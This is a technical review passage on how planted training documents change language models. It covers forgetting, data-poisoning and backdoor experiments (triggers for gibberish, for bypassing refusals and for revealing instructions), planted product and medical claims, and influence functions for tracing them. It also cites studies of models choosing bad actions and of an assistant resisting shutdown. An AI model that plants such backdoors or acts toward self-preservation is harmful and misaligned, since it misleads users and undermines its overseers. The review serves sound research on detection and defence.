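The learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in response to each batch, explains this result. It fell steadily to zero during the stage, so early documents had a strong effect on the model, most of which later training erased. Late documents had a weaker effect, but little training remained in which it could fade. These two differences happened to cancel. The model forgot more than the table shows, because the first copy saved after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, when some forgetting had already taken place.

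Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated forgetting without inserting anything. They used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes over time in a treated group and an untreated one. Here the treated group is the text in one part of the training data, and the untreated group is text that the developer set aside for validation:

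effect = (trained text after − trained text before) − (untrained text after − untrained text before)

Suppose the log-likelihood of a batch is −3.00 just before the model trains on it and −2.80 later. Over the same period, the log-likelihood of text the model never trained on rises from −3.02 to −2.87. The model improved by 0.15 on the untrained text, so only 0.05 of the batch's 0.20 improvement is due to training on the batch.

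The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it had trained on neither, and that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. The first assumption is reasonable when both groups are random samples of the same data, because spillover then improves the model equally on both. The same assumption would be risky for planted content. If the trained text were arXiv papers and the untrained text were Stack Exchange posts, spillover as uneven as in the OLMo 2 study would add about 0.035 nats to the estimate, which is more than the effect of insertion.

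Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised text more strongly and for longer, while the smallest showed no measurable memorisation. Much of what the models had memorised was no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data, and memorisation was strongest for the text they were trained on last.

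Speck and Shepard measured forgetting after a single early exposure to a passage. They used two passages, one about an invented person and one about a real person. Fifty steps after reading a passage, models predicted it better than models that had read the other, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. This held for all eight seeds. After the remaining 9,286 steps, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference for either passage. But they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 for the other. With only eight models and two passages, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.022 nats that Banaei and colleagues found with thousands of pairs.

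Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that timing had a stronger effect than Banaei and colleagues had found. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and restricted the insertions to one quarter of the run. The final model had not memorised the text when it appeared only in the first quarter, but when all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if they had been spread over the whole run. Banaei and colleagues caution that the cancellation in their results depends on their learning-rate schedule, so the two findings need not conflict.

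To test whether post-training would erase the remaining effect, Banaei and colleagues put both the treated model and the control through the official recipe, with the same data in the same order. The average effect fell to 70% of its earlier size after training on example answers, then rose to 90% after training on preferences. It was 89% in the version that corresponds to the released assistant.

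Post-training changed the effects of individual documents a lot, which the average does not show. The effects on individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so a document with a strong effect before post-training often had a weak one afterwards. The researchers also scored plain document text rather than answers in a conversation.

### Many experiments in one run

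A separate training run for each question is too expensive for most researchers, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten experiments in a single run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments altered 1.8%. One experiment added facts about invented people and things, another inserted answers to benchmark questions, and a third planted trigger phrases that made the model reveal its instructions. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave broadly the same results.

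Experiments can validly share a training run only if they do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this to mean that each experiment's outcome has the same probability distribution whether it runs alone or alongside any combination of the others. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, so they instead took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments each time.

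The test detected interference where the researchers expected it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference between their ten experiments, though they considered the test unsuitable for one. Brief training can also miss effects that build up over a full run.

Wei and colleagues checked more directly whether the categories of inserted text interfered with one another. They had randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. They then trained three more models, each with only one category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results for each category matched those from the model trained on all three.

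These checks found little spillover between experiments on different kinds of text, such as biographies and book passages, whereas the large spillover in the OLMo 2 study was from thousands of arXiv papers to other arXiv papers. A developer could therefore test planted claims about medicines, phones and elections in the same run, as long as each subject had its own held-out claims. Two rival phone brands would be a poor choice for separate experiments, because claims about one could affect what the model says about the other.

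### From likelier text to different answers

The effects that Banaei and colleagues report are not changes in what the model tells users. A gain of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to about 22 nats over a document of 1,000 tokens. That total could be spread evenly, making each token 2.2% more probable, which users would probably never notice. The same total could also fall almost entirely on five tokens that state a new fact, making each about 80 times more probable.

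Even when a model gets much better at predicting a text, the improvement may not carry over to another version of it. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX source code and later scored the text of the PDF versions. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the source, with an interval from 10% to 53%. A user's question usually resembles the planted document far less than one version of a paper resembles another.

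Wei and colleagues got very different results depending on what they measured. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to significantly change its log-likelihood in one of their larger models, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16 copies. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail with almost perfect accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name, which is closer to what a user would type.

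When the number of copies was high, a model trained on paraphrases of the biographies did better when given only the name than one trained on identical copies. But training on paraphrased multiple-choice exam questions did not teach the model to answer the originals. Whether a planted claim reaches users may therefore depend on how many ways its author has phrased it, as well as how often it appears.

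*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) measured answers directly. The researchers start with a saved copy of a partly trained model and the data it was trained on next. They pick questions the model learned to answer during that stretch of training, find documents that might have taught it the answers, replace or edit those documents, and repeat the stretch.

In one test, researchers removed every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". OLMo 2 models then answered fewer of the chosen questions correctly, but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half lowered accuracy to that baseline, but required replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other questions hardly changed either time. Many documents that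 don't state a fact apparently still help a model learn it, so deleting only those that obviously state the fact does not show what the model would have said without any of the documents that helped it learn the fact.

The method also worked for gender bias. Swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions made the models less likely to match pronouns to the stereotype.

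Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the training on the same data changed the models' answers, which they attribute to small irregularities in how the processors share the work. They had chosen only questions that the original model answered correctly, but after retraining on unchanged data, the models got only 78% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. The researchers therefore compared the edited run with the average of several unedited repeats, because a comparison with the original would have counted this drop as an effect of the editing. For the smaller model on a set of science questions, accuracy was 89.8% in the repeats and 48.3% after they replaced the documents that best matched the questions in a keyword search.

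But they tested each model at the end of the altered stretch of training, before further training could weaken the effect or remove it, or teach the facts again. Their figures are therefore closer to Banaei and colleagues' peaks than to the effect on a finished assistant.

Bordt and Pawelczyk tested a model at the end of its pretraining, and it correctly answered 25% of questions about facts they had invented. But during training, a program adjusted how often the facts appeared according to how well the model was learning them. The result shows that inserted facts can reach a model's answers, but not how large an effect a fixed number of documents would have.

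Coin-flip pairs could measure a true lift if the documents made claims that the assistant could be asked about. A developer could invent matched pairs of products, flip a coin to choose one from each pair, insert articles about the chosen products during training, and complete post-training as usual. The developer would then ask the assistant the same questions about both products in each pair and count how often it repeated the articles' claims. The difference between the two rates would be the lift, in the same units as in the tests of AI search.

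## How many planted training documents it takes to change a model's behaviour

A single planted document had only a tiny effect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, but a campaign consists of many. Several groups have trained models on different amounts of planted text to find out how many documents it takes to change what a model writes.

### The 250-document result

In the best-known of these experiments, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They designed the planted documents to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular rare phrase and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

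The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a given amount of computation. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and training set, they trained separate versions with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained every version three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

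They then had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 is enough to make the text visibly worse. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 on average at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size.

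The control in this comparison is the same model without the trigger, not a model trained without the planted documents, so a strange phrase might disturb any model. Anthropic's charts show this effect early in training, when the smallest model had seen hardly any planted documents. Its perplexity was between 200 and 350 with the trigger and between 25 and 50 without it. The difference then shrank, and in the runs with 100 planted documents it never grew again. Those runs therefore provide most of the evidence that the missing control would have provided.

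### Count or share

Earlier experiments set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly set it at 0.1% of all tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

If the effect depends on the planted documents' share of the training data, larger training sets are harder to influence. Reaching 0.0035% would take about 5,400 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 123,000 for a training set as large as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of planted documents instead, 250 would be enough in every case, and larger training sets would be easier to influence because developers collect them from more places where someone could plant a document.

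The results suggest that the effect depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the larger ones, although the documents made up a larger share of the smallest model's data.

But the larger models also had more training data, so two effects could have cancelled each other out. More ordinary text might dilute the planted documents, while larger models might need fewer examples to learn from. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects by varying the amount of ordinary text for the same model. In each case, the model began producing gibberish after a similar number of planted documents.

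Souly and colleagues tested a wider range in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of planted ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula requires about 17 planted examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The count rises by a fifth, while the share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. (The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data about as well.)

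These findings don't establish that 250 documents would affect a commercial model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours.

### What a dose-response curve adds

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes with the amount of treatment. Comparing one treated group with a control gives only two points on that curve, too few to show a threshold. Souly and colleagues tested several amounts and found that 100 documents failed, while in the larger models 250 did about as much as 500. The effect therefore has a threshold, above which more documents add little. If they had compared only 500 documents with none and found an increase in perplexity of about 400, a straight line between the two points would have wrongly predicted an increase of 80 from 100 documents, enough for visible gibberish.

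If the effect has a threshold, finding no effect from 100 documents does not mean that 200 would be harmless. An effect at 0.1% of the training data is also weak evidence of what a campaign a thousand times smaller would do.

Souly and colleagues also measured perplexity during training, which gives results for many more than three doses of planted documents. A model sees more planted documents as it learns from the rest of its training data, so either could explain a change in its behaviour. Comparing the runs with 250 and 500 planted documents separates the two. Models trained with 250 began producing gibberish 45% to 75% of the way through training, and those trained with 500 began after 20% to 25%. In both cases, the models had seen roughly 100 to 190 planted documents by then.

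Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens and varied the planted share from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. Gibberish clearly persisted at shares of 0.001% and above, so the threshold lies between 100,000 and 1 million planted tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold falls within that range, between about 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents).

Other outcomes might have no threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the general loss of quality as a power of the planted share of the training data, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it is trained. A curve measured on one model may therefore poorly predict the effect on another.

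### From a trigger to an ordinary preference

Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a narrow response, and it does not mean that the model now makes different claims about any subject. The phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so almost no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A planted claim about a car brand has to change the answers to users' ordinary questions despite everything else written about that brand.

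Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested such a claim without a trigger. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and trained models of five sizes at three doses, plus a comparison model of each size without the planted text. They measured how often a model gave a sentence favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over the comparison model in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of companies.

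| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The effect rises gradually and levels off at about 20 points. The absolute amount of planted text seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training data does. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data is 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data is about 284,000. The effects are 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, although the shares differ by a factor of ten. This comparison is only suggestive because model size also differed, but Souly and colleagues found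 the same pattern for gibberish.

The planted text was just 40 short passages for each pair of companies. Even at the lowest dose, each passage must have appeared roughly 200 times in the largest model's training data. A campaign with more varied text might work better or worse.

The doses also count only text that reached the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on a sample of web pages and running those pages through the Olmo 3 filters. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 72% of the comments on those pages, and filtering kept 5.5% of the extracted comments. At those rates, about 0.13% of pages tried would get a comment into the training data, so planting 250 documents this way would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

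### Whether the effect survives post-training

Instruction training removed most of the preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. In the largest, an increase of 11 to 19 points shrank to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, with no clear relation to the dose. With 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues found more persistence in 2024. They planted product preferences and false factual comparisons in 0.1% of the training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. A consistent bias remained after further training on example answers and on preferences between answers, and one model told a user that Texas is smaller than California. They also planted a trigger meant to make models answer harmful requests, but its effect did not measurably persist. The two groups used different post-training data, which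 may explain why their results for planted preferences differ. Both mainly compared the probabilities of fixed sentences, so neither shows how often an assistant would recommend the promoted product in its own words.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training. In a separate test, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on examples of German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor, but the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so ordinary post-training might remove less of it.

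More complex behaviour may also need more planted documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a triggered behaviour became more common in larger models when planted documents made up a fixed share of the training data. But in a single run, 2,500 documents produced the behaviour on only 1.4% of test prompts after full post-training.

### Medical misinformation

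Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical claims, which could harm users directly, into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* article. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

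The most popular open benchmarks did not detect the altered models, so researchers who used benchmark scores as their outcome would have concluded that the misinformation had no effect. The number of tokens in a 0.001% share also depends on the size of the training set. It is 1 million in a set of 100 billion tokens and 59 million in one the size of Olmo 3's.

### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when told in its prompt that it is an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

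The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not the second.

| Training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
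|---|---|---|
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

For text about AI misbehaving, the first three rows form a dose-response curve that rises and then flattens, though it is rough because the filter also removed neutral text about AI. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model was closer to guessing, but guessing can't explain the fall from 45% to 9%. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to produce a 36-point difference.

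The synthetic text came to 5.5 billion tokens, far more than in the other experiments and about 13,000 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Timing also mattered. The pretrained model's choices changed more when Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining than when they spread the full amount throughout. Waight and colleagues' state-scripted articles also had the advantage of coming last.

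After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model given good examples still chose the bad action less often (9% of the time) than the model trained on ordinary text (34%). The model given bad examples throughout its training also chose it less often than the ordinary model, although it had chosen it more often before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

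## Influence functions tested against retrained models

Influence functions start from a model's output, rather than from text that researchers planted or already suspected, as in the training experiments described so far. For each training document, they estimate how much the output would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training. If the estimates are accurate, a developer could trace a suspicious answer to the training documents that influenced it without planting anything. Researchers call this training data attribution, and they test it by removing documents, retraining the model and comparing the result with the estimates.

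### The formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training documents. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document z. (For a language model, it is minus the log-likelihood per token.) Suppose we give one document z a small extra weight ε. Training then has to minimise

average loss over all documents + ε × L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero for every parameter. If ε changes a little, the parameters have to move just enough to bring the slope back to zero. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, because in a steep-sided bowl a small movement changes the slope a lot. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, records this curvature. If ∇L(z) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the document's loss, the condition is

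H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

It remains to convert the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. Let f be any smooth measure of the output, such as the log-probability that the model names a certain product. Its rate of change is

df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing a document takes away its original weight of 1/N, where N is the number of documents, so the influence function gives a predicted effect of ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z) ÷ N.

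The influence formula can be checked by hand on an average. If the training data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 2. At that point, the slope of the loss for the number 10 is 2 − 10 = −8. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1 and θ moves at a rate of 8 per unit of ε. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/5, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.6. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 0.

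The prediction is too small because the formula follows a straight line, while the true mean, (2 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), follows a curve. When k of the N numbers in an average are removed, the predicted shift is (N − k)/N of the true one, or four fifths here. This error is negligible for one document in a billion, but large when the removed documents contain most of the evidence on a subject.

### Scaling it up to language models

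For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to store. A common approximation, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and represents each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other summarising the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by correcting its estimate of the curvature in each direction.

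Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million. In one test, they looked for the pretraining text behind an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages.

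Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, ignored the assistant's post-training, and left out the model's attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out those layers lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 in a test on a model with fewer than two million parameters.

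The formula also requires a gradient for every training document. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) point out in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Methods such as TRAK and TrackStar therefore project each gradient onto a much smaller number of coordinates. Heo and colleagues also reduce each coordinate to little more than its sign. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts storage from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes per document.

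Computing and storing each of these compressed gradients took about a quarter of a second on one processor. If web pages took as long as the fine-tuning examples in that test, processing the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take a thousand processors about four weeks, and the gradients would fill 1.1 petabytes. A large developer could afford this, but few outside researchers could.

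Path-based methods don't assume that training has reached a minimum. They start with the change a document made to the parameters when the model trained on it, and estimate how each later training step altered that change. In the simplest case, each step multiplies it by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. The document's estimated effect is the change that remains at the end of training, multiplied by the gradient of the output. A simpler method, TracIn, compares the gradients of the document and the output at several points during training and adds up the results.

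Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. They briefly train one copy of the model towards its own output and another copy away from it, then rank the training passages by how differently the two copies predict them. The method requires no stored gradients, but they have to run both copies over the training data for every output they investigate.

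### Checking the scores by retraining

The obvious check on an influence score is to remove the document, retrain the model and see what changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. For one document in a large training set, it is usually far too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even retraining on unchanged data alters many answers.

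The standard test, the linear datamodeling score, therefore removes many documents at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a new model on each subset, and measure the same output f in every model. They also predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the documents in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs. It is 1 if the predictions rank the models in the same order as the measurements, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

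Suppose a method predicts that models trained on subsets A, B, C and D will repeat a claim with increasing probability, but the actual order is A, C, B, D. Two subsets are each one place out, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

A real test needs many more subsets, each with its own training run. Even a perfect linear datamodeling score would not make influence scores a measure of lift, because it is a rank correlation and does not depend on the size of the predicted effects. If a method underestimated every effect by a factor of ten, its score would not change.

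Heo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their compressed scores, at 384 kilobytes per document, predicted the retrained models about as well as K-FAC did with full gradients of 162 megabytes. Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for those they checked only how closely their rankings agreed with EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better, but this may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

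A simpler test removes the top-ranked documents and retrains once. Berdoz and colleagues did this for four passages written by a small model trained on old books. Removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training passages made the retrained model worse at predicting the original model's output. Removing passages chosen by other methods, including BM25 (a standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords), had a smaller effect. Four outputs are too few to show which method is best in general, but this test measures the effect of removal directly.

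### What the formula estimates

Influence functions predict retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks, they often do not. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five causes:

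- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones. A neural network has many minima, and the retrained model may end up in a different one.
- The Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse. Researchers fix this by adding a constant to its diagonal, a step called damping, which in effect keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Any further training changes the model in ways unrelated to the missing document.
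- The formula follows a straight line, as in the example of the average.
- Computers find H⁻¹ ∇L(z) only approximately.

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three causes accounted for most of the disagreement. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are fairly accurate but describe something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimise

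average change in the model's predictions + ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the trained parameters and λ is the amount of damping. The change in predictions is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. When ε is negative, the resulting model is worse at predicting document z but otherwise changes as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this quantity, rather than an approximation of the original formula.

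A model that forgets a planted page can differ from one that was never trained on it. If the page appeared early in training, it could have affected what the model learned from later pages, and forgetting the page at the end of training would not undo that. Measuring lift therefore requires a model that was never trained on the page. Bae and colleagues argue that the model that forgets is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is reasonable because identifying candidates doesn't require exact effects.

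This also limits what one can conclude from the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, not retraining, so they did not establish whether the assistant would have accepted being shut down without the Hal scene in its training data.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to other attribution methods. It classifies each method by the change it makes to a document's role in training and by how the model then responds.

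| Method | Change to the document | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | More weight | One further training step |
| Path-based methods | More weight | The combined effect of steps along the training path |
| Influence functions | Very slightly more weight | A move to the new minimum nearby |
| Leave-one-out | Removal | A new training run |

Li and colleagues showed that these differences matter even without approximation errors. They used a logistic regression model to classify pictures of clothes, because its loss has a single minimum and the effects can be calculated precisely. They ranked the training pictures by the effect of one further training step and by the effect of moving to the new minimum, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Two methods can therefore disagree about which documents matter even when both calculations are correct.

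### Finding harmful fine-tuning examples

Attribution has worked well when harmful examples made up a substantial part of a small training set. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples paired the same trigger with correct answers in different contexts, so searching for the trigger would also have flagged harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the trigger produced the wrong answer 80.9% of the time in the intended context.

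TracIn found most of the poisoned examples when it measured the model's output by the raw score for the answer token. Of the 10% of training examples that it ranked highest, 84% were poisoned, compared with about 10% of randomly selected examples. Removing that top 10% and retraining the model reduced the trigger's success rate to about 5% and hardly changed accuracy on clean questions.

The result depended heavily on the output measure. When the measure was the loss on the entire response, including the explanation, only 50% of TracIn's top-ranked examples were poisoned. An auditor investigating a planted product recommendation should therefore measure the probability of the product's name, not of the whole answer. The auditor may need to try several measures, because Li and colleagues found that none was best for every method and task. TRAK did little better than random selection with any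 of the four measures they tried.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for training examples that produce a broader trait. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or similar faults. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the model's score for "evil" behaviour, as judged by another language model. Training on only the highest-ranked examples raised the score.

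According to the same paper, influence scores based on a single answer favour documents with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues therefore measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, and this method worked best on all four datasets. A much simpler filter, which scores each example by how strongly it activates that direction, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. For 1,000 examples, it took 57 seconds instead of 1,161.

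In both experiments, harmful examples made up between a tenth and half of the fine-tuning data, and few other examples taught the same behaviour. Planted pages are a far smaller share of pretraining data, which contains billions of other pages, some of which may independently make the same claim.

### Tracing grammar and facts in pretraining data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution on pretraining data. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and others on the same data without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated particular facts. They selected test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference. For each item, they counted how many of the ten training sentences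 ranked highest by attribution came from the removed set.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set, but for reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did. For facts, the highest shares were 35% for a model trained on a mixture of openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Keyword search with BM25 found the right sentences every time for reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts. This was partly because the main test compared each true statement with a false one that differed only in the answer, so any mention of that answer affected the keyword score.

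Many of the results counted as incorrect for facts were still related to the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, while 19% mentioned both. The sentences that mentioned one half may still have helped the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues' removal tests suggest. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that filtering lowered accuracy on well-covered Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Retraining without the top-ranked sentences would have shown whether K-FAC had scored them wrongly or they had been wrongly labeled incorrect.

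Other top-ranked sentences look more like errors. About 22% had no verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A planted headline or product listing could get a high score for the same reason.

A planted claim about an invented brand should be easier to trace than a well-known fact like the capital of France, because few unrelated pages mention the brand. But keyword search would also find the planted pages easily, so attribution would be more useful for other claims.

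### Errors along the training path

Path-based methods come closer to how models learn, but they have to describe the training procedure correctly. Most assume stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. Developers usually train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's movement separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They tested it and the stochastic gradient descent version on models trained with AdamW.

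To measure the true effect, they left one example out of a single training step and then repeated all the remaining steps. This is close to measuring the effect of training on one planted page. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects for some of their tests.

| Model | Learning rate | Standard method | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
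| Image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right formula roughly doubled the correlation for the two language models. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation the method makes at every step. Each step's error grows with the learning rate, and the errors add up over more steps. The AdamW version ranked the effects almost perfectly for examples the model read shortly before training ended.

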